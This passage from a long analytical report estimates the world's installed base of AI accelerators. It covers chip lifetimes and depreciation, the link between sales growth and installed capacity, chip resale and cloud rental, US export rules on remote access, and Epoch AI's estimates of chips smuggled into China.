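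Some owners replace chips sooner. Cao and colleagues put the typical time from delivery to removal at around three years, and V100s became cheap because several waves of them had reached the second-hand market. This is consistent with longer lives, because Cao's team put 128 of those used V100s back to work in its own cluster. Even if first owners normally replace chips after three years, that is weak evidence of when the chips stop running.

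### What the accounts show

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected life, usually in equal yearly amounts. Kshirsagar uses the example of Microsoft, which spends about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that goes to computing hardware, Microsoft would charge about $13 billion a year against profits with a three-year life, but $6.5 billion with a six-year life. Investors care so much about the choice because it changes reported profits even though the hardware is the same.

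Companies have both lengthened and shortened their depreciation schedules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), Amazon lengthened its server schedule from three years to four in January 2020. The schedule had reached six years by the time Amazon cut it to five for some servers in 2025. Meta extended its estimate of useful life the same year. Kshirsagar gives five to six years as the usual schedule for AI chips, while Nvidia has defended four to six years, citing its customers' experience.

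US accounting rules allow two companies to assign different useful lives to identical chips. National Law Review explains that each company must base its estimate on how it expects to use its own equipment, and may revise it when new information arrives. The estimates cover broad classes of servers and network equipment, not just AI accelerators.

Counting working chips from these depreciation schedules would produce errors. When Amazon shortened its schedule from six years to five, the affected servers in their sixth year would have dropped out of the count even if they were still running. A five-year schedule would treat an A100 server installed in 2020 as retired in 2025, but Amazon said that all of its A100 servers were still in service in February 2026. The schedules can also miss recent purchases. The large cloud companies hold more than $100 billion of unfinished construction and equipment,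 which they start depreciating only once it enters service.

### What a three-year life would remove

The dispute over lifetimes could in principle change the world total a great deal, but so far it has changed it little. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists sales by quarter, so a reader can test a lifetime by removing the older quarters and adding up the rest. Sales in the table through the end of September 2025 total 16.5 million H100e, or 19.3 million chips. A strict three-year life removes everything sold before October 2022, which is about 589,000 A100s and 6,000 early H100s. A two-year life, the lower end of Burry's range, removes everything sold before October 2023.

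| Retire every chip after | H100e removed | Share of H100e | Chips removed | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.19 million | 1.2% | 0.60 million | 3.1% |
| Two years | 1.04 million | 6.3% | 2.31 million | 12.0% |

Assuming a three-year life removes a larger share of chips than of computing power, because the chips removed average only about a third of an H100 each. Their removal would therefore change a registry's chip count proportionally more than an analyst's estimate of computing power. In H100e, even assuming a two-year life makes less difference than the uncertainty about how many chips the companies sold.

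Steady failures can remove more computing power than a three-year cut-off, because they also affect the newest and largest batches. Weighted by computing power, the average chip in the table was about 0.8 years old. A permanent loss of 3% a year would therefore have removed roughly 2.4% of the total, twice as much as retiring every chip at three years old. At 11% a year, the rate if all the Llama 3 failures had been permanent, the loss would have been about 8%.

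Epoch AI's older series, which covers Nvidia chips to the end of 2024, does subtract failed hardware. The researchers found an average of 2.9 years between failures in an earlier study of Titan and about nine years for Llama 3. They assumed a mean life of five years, roughly the geometric mean of the two, and noted that many of the failures may not have been permanent. When they tried a mean of three years instead, total computing power fell from about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second to about 3 × 10²¹. That effect is much bigger than 1.2%, partly because they let lifetimes vary, and with a spread of 1.5 years around a mean of three, about one chip in six fails within 18 months. The estimated growth rate was 2.3-fold a year under both assumptions.

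The newer table also undercounts chips in use, because it begins in 2022 and leaves out every chip sold earlier. The older series implies that Nvidia chips equivalent to 0.3 to 0.4 million H100s were in use around the start of that year. Some of them, such as Amazon's first A100s, were apparently still running in 2026. The working hardware the table omits from before 2022 may therefore roughly equal the retired hardware it still counts from the months after.

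If cumulative sales had reached nearly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, retiring chips after three years would still have removed less than 3% of that computing power. The next chips to reach that age, sold in the year to September 2024, total 3.9 million H100e, almost four times all earlier sales in the table. They will all be at least three years old by the autumn of 2027.

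## How growth sets the gap between the two measures

The one-year share is the fraction of the installed base sold within the last twelve months. The higher it is, the closer a year's sales come to the whole installed base. It depends mostly on the growth factor, g, the number by which sales multiply in a year. In 2025, most chips were so new that retiring every chip at three years old would have removed only about 1% of the world's computing power.

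### The one-year share under steady growth

Suppose that sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year and that this year's sales are 100 units of computing power. Sales were then 40 units last year, 16 the year before, 6.4 the year before that, and so on. Sales across all years total about 167 units, so this year's make up 60% of the total.

The same sum works for any growth factor above 1. If this year's sales are S and no chip ever retires,

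installed base = S × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = S ÷ (1 − 1/g)

and dividing S by the installed base gives

one-year share = 1 − 1/g

Now suppose that every chip works for exactly L years and then retires. The sum stops after L terms, which makes the installed base smaller and the one-year share larger:

one-year share = (1 − 1/g) ÷ (1 − g^−L)

The term g^−L is the fraction of all accelerators sold that have been retired. With 2.5-fold annual growth and a three-year life, it is 1 ÷ 2.5³, or 6.4%. Excluding these retired accelerators raises the one-year share from 60% to 64%.

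The table below uses three growth factors. Epoch AI has published estimates of 3.3 and 2.5. The third, 1.3, is hypothetical and represents constant world spending on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so with constant spending, sales of computing power would grow about 1.3-fold a year.

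| Growth factor | One-year share, 3-year life | 5-year life | No retirement | Doubling time of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 72% | 70% | 70% | 7 months |
| 2.5 | 64% | 61% | 60% | 9 months |
| 1.3 | 42% | 32% | 23% | 2 years 8 months |

The choice of lifetime changes the share by two percentage points at a growth factor of 3.3 and by 19 points at a factor of 1.3. If nothing retires, half of the installed computing power is younger than the doubling time, so at 2.5-fold growth half of it is less than nine months old.

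An official who knew only that buyers had received 10 million H100e this year could use the formula to estimate the installed base. With 2.5-fold annual growth, the estimate would be 15.6 million if chips last three years and 16.7 million if they last forever. With 1.3-fold growth, it would be 23.6 million or 43.3 million. So annual sales give a good estimate of the installed base when growth is fast, because chip lifetime then makes little difference, but not when growth is slow. If annual sales were constant, the one-year share would be one divided by the lifetime in years, or a third for chips that last three years and a fifth for chips that last five.

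In Epoch AI's older series, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, chips added in the past year account for about 57% of the total. The growth rate also affects how quickly a registry of new chips comes to cover most chips in use, and how quickly a country cut off from supply falls behind.

### Testing the formula on actual sales

Real sales don't grow at a constant rate, but the formula still fits Epoch AI's January 2026 table. The table's quarterly estimates add up to 16.5 million H100e from the start of 2022 to September 2025, with 11.6 million of that in the last four quarters. The one-year share was 70%, as the formula predicts for 3.3-fold growth.

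This match is less impressive than it looks because it follows from arithmetic. If nothing retires, then however unevenly sales have grown, the one-year share always equals 1 − 1/G, where G is the factor by which cumulative sales grew that year. Cumulative sales grew 3.3-fold that year, from 5.0 to 16.5 million H100e, so the share had to be 70%.

A stricter test is to predict the one-year share from sales growth. Sales rose from about 1.4 million H100e in the third quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, a factor of 2.9. At that growth rate, the formula gives a one-year share of 65%. The actual share was five points higher because sales had grown even faster in 2023, leaving fewer old chips than steady 2.9-fold growth would have. This error is small enough for most purposes, but it would be larger after a sharper change in growth.

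The 70% share also depends little on what the table leaves out. Adding the 0.3 to 0.4 million H100e of Nvidia chips from before 2022 would lower it to about 68%. Retiring every chip at three years old would raise it to 71%, and at two years old to 75%.

The January table covers only part of the last quarter of 2025, but a later Epoch AI dataset on price and performance covers the full year. For each quarter since the start of 2023, it lists the spending on each main type of chip and the performance per dollar. Multiplying these gives computing power, and 2025 accounts for about 71% of the three-year total. The dataset measures performance in TPP, and a B300 has roughly one and a half times the TPP of a B200. Counting the two chips as equal, as H100e does, lowers 2025's share to about 68%.

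The earlier extrapolation to September 2026 put the total at nearly 40 million H100e ever sold. In that projection, about 23 million of them, or a little under 60%, are sold in the final twelve months.

### Why the installed base and sales can grow at different rates

Under steady growth, each year's sales are g times the previous year's, so cumulative sales also grow g-fold each year. When sales growth speeds up or slows down, the two growth rates differ. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, cumulative sales grew 3.3-fold and quarterly sales 2.9-fold. Epoch AI found a similar difference for calendar year 2025, when the global stock tripled and newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024.

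The installed base grows faster than sales when sales are slowing, because its growth depends on the size of this year's sales relative to all the chips already installed. Suppose the installed base is 100, of which 60 was sold in the past year. If buyers take another 60 next year, sales haven't grown, but the installed base rises by 60%, ignoring retirements. If sales instead fall by half, to 30, the installed base still rises by 30%, so a government could truthfully announce that sales to a market had halved while the computing power there was growing by almost a third.

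When sales growth slows, accelerator lifetimes also take time to become important. The next table starts with the same installed base after a long period of 2.5-fold annual growth, then assumes that sales grow only 1.3-fold a year.

| Years since the slowdown | Annual sales | Installed base, no retirement | Installed base, 3-year life | Reduction due to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 94 | 6% |
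| 1 | 78 | 178 | 162 | 9% |
| 2 | 101 | 279 | 239 | 14% |
| 3 | 132 | 411 | 311 | 24% |

In the first year, the installed base still grows by more than 70% under either assumption, though sales grow by only 30%. Cumulative sales can stand in tolerably well for the installed base for a year or two. By the third year, ignoring retirement overstates the installed base by about a third. The error keeps growing because large batches sold during the boom are reaching the end of their assumed lives, and new sales are no longer much larger than those batches. Analysts would therefore have some warning before they needed good data on retirements, but they would have to start collecting it before the totals looked wrong.

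### Two estimates of growth from Epoch AI

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the total computing capacity available from AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) put the growth of new capacity at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because the first figure tracks the installed base and the second tracks additions to it, the lower second figure does not by itself show that growth of the installed base slowed sharply between January and October.

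That would be a mistake, partly because both figures describe sales. The January statement was about total capacity, but Epoch's researchers had fitted its trend to the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. Total capacity and quarterly sales would grow at the same rate under steady growth, but sales hadn't grown steadily. The October wording, which refers to new capacity, describes the calculation more accurately.

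The two estimates differ mainly in their starting dates. The January trend included 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold, a surge Epoch AI connects with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100. The October trend begins after that surge. The slower rate was already present in the January table, where quarterly sales rose from 0.92 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6-fold a year. Most of the difference between 3.3 and 2.5 therefore reflects a slowdown that had happened by early 2024, almost two years before Epoch published the first figure.

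The January estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which excludes 2.5. The two results are still compatible because the interval measures uncertainty about the average trend since 2022, assuming a constant rate, and gives little information about whether the rate changed.

3.3 also happened to be the right growth factor for the installed base in the year to September 2025, but it was unlikely to stay right, because the growth rate of the installed base gradually approaches that of sales. If Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power refers to the installed base, it would fit such a decline and imply that the past year's chips made up 62% of the total. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run AI agents would imply a share of 78%.

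### Whether growth is slowing

Growth in computing power sold equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in constant 2025 dollars, separates the two factors.

| | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 compared with 2023 | × 3.1 | × 1.2 | × 3.8 |
| 2025 compared with 2024 | × 1.6 | × 1.9 | × 3.1 |

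Spending growth fell sharply in 2025, but much better chips made up for most of the fall. The 2024 figures are somewhat too high because Epoch's data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only that year. Nvidia's accounts don't have that problem and show the same pattern. Over three fiscal years, its compute revenue, as compiled by Epoch AI, grew 3.4-fold from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion, then 2.6-fold to $102.3 billion. Growth in its AI sales has since settled at around 70% a year.

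Performance per dollar may not keep rising as fast as it did in 2025. It has improved by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but the rate was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With spending growing 1.7-fold a year, the average improvement would give a growth factor of 2.5, and a return to 6% would give 1.8. At 1.8, the one-year share would be 44% without retirement and 54% with a three-year life. Lifetimes would then matter noticeably, though much less than at a growth factor of 1.3.

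Recent sales data show some signs of a further slowdown. With B200s and B300s again counted as equal, the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025 was about 2.3 times that of a year earlier, compared with 2.9 times in the third quarter. A single quarter is weak evidence, especially since Blackwell sales first became substantial in the year-earlier quarter. Epoch AI also found some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The data didn't yet include any sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

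The computing power of Google's TPU shipments grew about 2.5-fold over roughly a year, in line with the world trend. Somala and You (2026) describe a faster rise over a single quarter in *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026*.

Construction figures suggest continued growth. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) reports that this spending, which excludes servers and racks, rose 73% in a year, the fastest growth in over a year. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis expect building to speed up, with the world adding more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, about twice what the investor Brad Gerstner expects. They count more than 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses already in an advanced stage of construction. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the forecast, but buildings that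 already have their cooling and electrical equipment are better evidence than Gerstner's guess. They don't guarantee chip sales, though, and the firm warns that the shortage could move from buildings to chips.

The difficulty of financing further growth is a stronger reason to expect an eventual slowdown. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep increasing that spending, they would then need to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. In May, Epoch AI estimated that total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. At 70% growth, it would pass $2.8 trillion within two years, which would be hard to finance unless AI brought in far more revenue.

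The evidence so far supports a worldwide growth factor of about 2.5, possibly somewhat lower, but not one close to 1.3. Annual sales therefore remain a good guide to the worldwide installed base. They can be a much worse guide for a single country or company, which may stop buying while the rest of the world continues.

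## Resale, relocation and rental of chips already sold

A country can gain computing power without buying new chips. Its companies can buy used chips, move chips they already own from a data centre abroad, or rent chips in another country and use them over the network. Figures for new sales don't include any of this, so an estimate for one country based on them can be badly wrong.

### The market for used chips

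The sellers of used chips are mostly cloud companies and other large owners making room for newer ones. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions that US data centres were already decommissioning H200s but doesn't say how many.

It is less clear who buys the chips. Princeton CITP points out that a used H100 is useful only to someone with power, cooling, networking and the expertise to run it. Most businesses rent computing power instead, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers. This is a good reason to expect weak demand from buyers who can get new chips. It applies less in countries where export rules block the newest models, because buyers there have more reason to pay for old ones.

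The few known resale prices are inconsistent. Cao and colleagues found a price of $18,500 for a used H100 in March 2026, which is 62–84% of the price of a new one in 2025, while the *National Law Review* article put the value at less than half by the third year. For the A100, rental prices provide indirect evidence. In December 2025 it rented for 64% of the price of an H100, with about a third of the computing power. If resale prices followed the same pattern, buyers would pay about twice as much per H100e for an A100 as for an H100.

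Resale volumes are the largest gap in the evidence. Princeton CITP's note gives none, and Epoch AI's sales database covers only new deliveries. As a rough ceiling, if every first owner sold its chips after three years, about 1 million H100e from Epoch AI's table would have reached the used market by the autumn of 2026, and almost four times as much would follow within a year. The true figures are probably much lower, since some owners keep their chips far longer. Even so, 1 million H100e, a small part of the world total, would be a very large addition to most countries' installed bases.

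Workshops in China repair Nvidia chips that their owners can't legally replace with new ones, which keeps those chips in the installed base without adding to anyone's sales. Suppose that Chinese companies own 100,000 restricted chips and that 3% fail each year. Without repairs, about 86,000 would still work after five years. If workshops could fix half of the failed chips, about 93,000 would. With an 11% failure rate, repairs would raise the number from 56,000 to 75,000. The actual rates in China are uncertain, because none of the failure records described earlier comes from its repair shops. But an analyst who applied an American cloud company's scrapping rate to China would probably underestimate how many chips still work there.

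### Export rules after the first sale

US export rules still apply when a chip is resold. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's user or purpose within one foreign country, so it can happen without the chip leaving its rack.

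A chip doesn't become exempt from these rules as it ages, because wear doesn't change the total processing performance (TPP) on its datasheet. Even the A100, at 4,992, is just above the 4,800 threshold. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, so being made by TSMC in Taiwan doesn't exempt a chip.

A Malaysian company that wants to sell its old H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required one for transfers to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It applies whoever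 the buyer is, though US-headquartered companies are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

BIS can also attach conditions to the original sale. Its licences for H200 exports to China restrict resale and re-export and require exporters to identify the downstream users. Tang and Tran doubt that US officials can check compliance once the chips are in China, where owners can redirect them and shell companies can hide who benefits.

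Licence applications give BIS a record of some used-chip sales, but its rules also cover many more that need no licence and so don't appear in those applications. For example, one American company can sell H100s to another inside the United States, and a Japanese company can normally sell them to another in Japan.

### Owner, location and user

Renting chips gives a company more computing power without adding to anyone's installed base. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mostly on Google and Amazon. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, so a count by owner would put it close to zero, even though it probably used more computing power at the end of 2025 than any other leading AI developer.

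| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates from Epoch AI cover research, training and inference. It relied on the developers' disclosures of electrical power where it could, and added financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own work on data centres. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips among AI research, cloud customers and other products. Google's own TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100e, more than twice the central estimate for DeepMind's use.

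The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. A user's computing power can also grow at a different rate from the installed base, because a cloud company can give one customer capacity that would otherwise have gone to another. OpenAI's computing power rose about 4.5-fold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

Combining counts of chips by owner with counts by user can count the same chips twice. For example, SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so those chips are listed under SpaceX in a count by owner and under its customers in a count by user.

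### Chinese customers abroad

The same separation of owner and user lets Chinese companies use chips that they can't import. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These chips amount to 37,500 H100e and are owned and located in Japan. The price comes to $80,000 per chip, about twice what a B200 costs to buy, which is plausible if it also covers several years of power, buildings and staff.

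Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese customers to use much of the region's new capacity, which they have reserved in contracts lasting five to seven years. Contracts that long make rented chips a fairly stable part of a company's computing power.

The amount of US compute that China rents through the cloud is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. For the upper bound, she starts with the 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the capacity set aside for leading US developers leaves 11 million. Sorting through the smaller buyers lowers this to about 9 million.

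That upper bound is the capacity cloud companies could rent to anyone, so China could reach it only by displacing every other customer. King thinks the lower bound is much closer to the truth. The lower bound comes from press reports about particular deals, which can miss some rentals and may include capacity that isn't running yet. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate about 1 million.

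Even the lower bound would raise the computing power available to Chinese companies by about 60%, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. The lower bound is also about as large as the median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025, which is 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Cloud companies probably have better figures in their billing systems, since they meter their customers' use. But King knows of no provider that shares its total for Chinese customers with the public or the US government. Even a provider's own total could be too low, because customers can hide behind intermediaries. Providers can also, as Tang and Tran note, cut off access immediately, which nobody can do with a chip that has shipped.

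### The legal status of rental

Until November 2026, US export rules generally allowed these rentals. BIS had said in advisory opinions since 2009 that a cloud service is not an export, because the customer receives computing power while the chip stays where it is.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to chips. The House of Representatives passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026, as reported in Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). As of 30 July, the Senate had not voted on its companion bill, according to Freshfields, which thought Congress might add the measure to the annual defence bill.

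The Senate version covers only the rental of basic infrastructure, such as servers on which customers run their own software. IAPS warns that a Chinese company could avoid it by training the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. The House version is broad enough to cover finished online software, possibly including access to AI models. A count of rented chips under the Senate version could therefore miss a lot of use, while the House version would cover services that are hard to measure in chips.

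BIS didn't wait for Congress. Its November rule uses the existing powers over exports, re-exports and transfers, and applies them to chips going to data centres that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or the other listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. In H100s that is

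12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

or roughly 300 B200s. Tencent's deal in Japan is about 50 times as large.

This threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to a particular group of users, including power from chips bought years ago, rather than to annual sales or a country's installed base. If a data centre takes on these users after its chips arrive, whoever holds the chips at that point needs a licence, even if that company had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served these users above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

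The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, so an operator has to know both who its customers are and what they do with the chips.

A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several providers. BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network, but ten unconnected providers could each rent the same customer 700 H100s. Some of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, a regulator might have to set its threshold ten times lower. Even so, training one large model is much less convenient with 7,000 chips in ten places than with 7,000 in one building.

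The gap is larger for data centres inside the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs at home is never exported, so the November rule appears not to cover a Chinese customer who rents it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS authority over such rentals.

Tang and Tran expect some customers to switch to buying or smuggling chips if tighter rental rules make cloud access harder, and to rent less if they can buy H200s legally. Rentals could therefore fall while ownership rises, and an official who tracked only rentals or only ownership would misjudge the change in total computing power.

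### A cloud company replaces 100,000 H100s

A hypothetical American cloud company has 100,000 H100s and no spare electricity. It replaces them with 68,000 B200s, about as many as the same power supply can run. The B200s are equivalent in computing power to 170,000 H100s (170,000 H100e). The company sells the H100s to a data-centre company in Japan, which rents 40,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer and the other 60,000 to Japanese customers. All the chips are running by the end of the year, none has failed, and the American company serves only American customers.

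| Change over the year, in H100e | United States | Japan | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales of new chips | 170,000 | 0 | 0 | 170,000 |
| Installed base, by location | +70,000 | +100,000 | 0 | +170,000 |
| Computing power, by user | +70,000 | +60,000 | +40,000 | +170,000 |

All three counts give the same world total but divide it differently among countries. In annual sales, all the growth is attributed to the United States, although 100,000 H100e of it ended up in Japan. A count by location includes that amount under Japan but still shows nothing for China. The choice between counting chips and measuring computing power also matters, since the United States has 32,000 fewer chips than before but more computing power.

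If a company shipped 100,000 H100s from its American data centre to Japan, an analyst who estimated each country's installed base from cumulative sales would overstate the American figure by 100,000 H100e and understate Japan's by the same amount. If the analyst noticed that the chips had left the American data centre and assumed that the company had scrapped them, the American figure would be right, but the figures for Japan and the world would each be 100,000 H100e too low.

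The rental to the Chinese developer is more than 50 times the November threshold. If the American company knows about the plan when it ships the chips, it needs a licence. If the Japanese company finds the Chinese customer later, it needs one. If BIS refuses the licence and the rental ends, the Chinese developer immediately loses the use of 40,000 H100e, but annual sales and both countries' installed bases don't change.

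## What smuggling data show about both measures

Before an AI chip is smuggled, Nvidia or a server maker has usually sold it to a company that may lawfully receive it, often in Southeast Asia, and recorded the revenue. Someone then sends the chip on to China without a US licence, which is called diversion. Global annual sales figures are still correct, but anyone who estimates each country's installed base from sales will put the chip in the wrong country.

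For example, suppose that a Malaysian cloud company buys 10,000 B200s, worth 25,000 H100e, and 4,000 of them end up in China.

| In H100e | Recorded sales | Installed base estimated from sales | Actual installed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 25,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| World | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

An analyst who learns of the diversion should move 10,000 H100e from Malaysia's total to China's. Adding them to China without subtracting them from Malaysia would count the same chips twice and raise the world total to 35,000. By Epoch AI's central estimate, 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, and these are likewise part of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

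A total for smuggled chips is also closer to cumulative sales than to an installed base. It includes any chips that have since failed, and some of the chips may still be in a dealer's warehouse. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems (quoted in Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*), so owners may also struggle to keep large clusters running.

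### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI based its April 2026 estimate on two models. One starts with chips leaving lawful supply chains, and the other with chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two models should produce similar estimates. Both cover only chips physically moved into China, not chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

The diversion model uses a database of cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. It leaves out attempts known to have failed, which matters because prosecutors often describe orders that were never completed. In one case Gerut describes, three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance checks stopped the deal.

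| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Two cases make up about 89% of the computing power, and both figures are uncertain.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips covers all of those purchases and assumes that half the chips were B200s.

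The prosecutors gave a dollar value for only part of what reached China, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, or about 16,000 chips at the same average price per chip. The prosecutors also alleged that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants went to China, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the diverted amount.

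Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has recorded imports of 50,000 more chips than an inventory of its data centres found. As of April, nobody had shown that the missing chips were in China, so the model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number there.

The researchers then make two corrections, assuming that the allegations are about 80% accurate (90% interval 61–94%) and that journalists and investigators have detected about 25% of all diversion (interval 10–80%, though an endnote gives the upper end as 60%). A rough calculation takes the middle of the range for the two big cases, which lowers the alleged total to about 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80% leaves 153,000, and dividing that by the 25% detection rate gives the estimate.

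| Share of diversion detected | Implied total, in H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone can account for almost all of the interval's width.

The detection rate is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it. The researchers based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They argue that it should be higher than for many other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. That is plausible, but applying a single rate to all cases is a strong assumption. A 25% rate implies three undetected cases for every known case the size of Supermicro or Megaspeed. Very large diversions are probably easier to notice than small ones, so the calculation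 probably adds too much for large cases and too little for small ones.

### From dealers in China to a total

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, because journalists published fewer counts that year.

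Sales per dealer are far less certain, with a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers all sold at the low end, their total would be about 15,000 chips a year; at the high end, it would be 900,000. The model avoids these extremes because it varies sales from dealer to dealer, so large and small dealers partly offset each other. It also allows for sales across the whole market to rise or fall together.

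Epoch AI allowed for larger dealers from April to July 2025, when the United States had banned sales of the H20 to China. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China in that period, almost $400 million of it through one dealer. Epoch AI also adds chips that companies import themselves, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

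This method can count the same chip more than once. If one dealer sells 1,000 chips to another, who sells them to a laboratory, their reported sales total 2,000 chips. Some chips on the market may also have entered China legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 A100s before the United States restricted the model in October 2022.

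Purchase records from the final users would help, but few are public. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, found that universities and research institutions in China acquired at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. That is far below 0.1% of what Epoch AI's model implies for the period. The contracts confirm that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but they are weak evidence of the total because they don't cover the technology companies that would buy most of the chips. C4ADS also found that the chips were often hidden in large orders for many products.

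### Combining the two models

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 H100e is closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000. In each simulated trial, the researchers took a weighted average of one result from each model, and the very high results that both models occasionally produce pull up many of these averages.

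Averaging also narrows the range. The combined 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and its lower end is higher than that of either model alone because a very low result from one model is usually averaged with an ordinary result from the other. This narrowing is reasonable if the two models make unrelated errors, but they share some evidence. Five cases appear in both sets, and the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale may include some of the Supermicro servers. To the extent that both models are wrong in the same direction, the true uncertainty is wider than the combined interval.

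### The estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk

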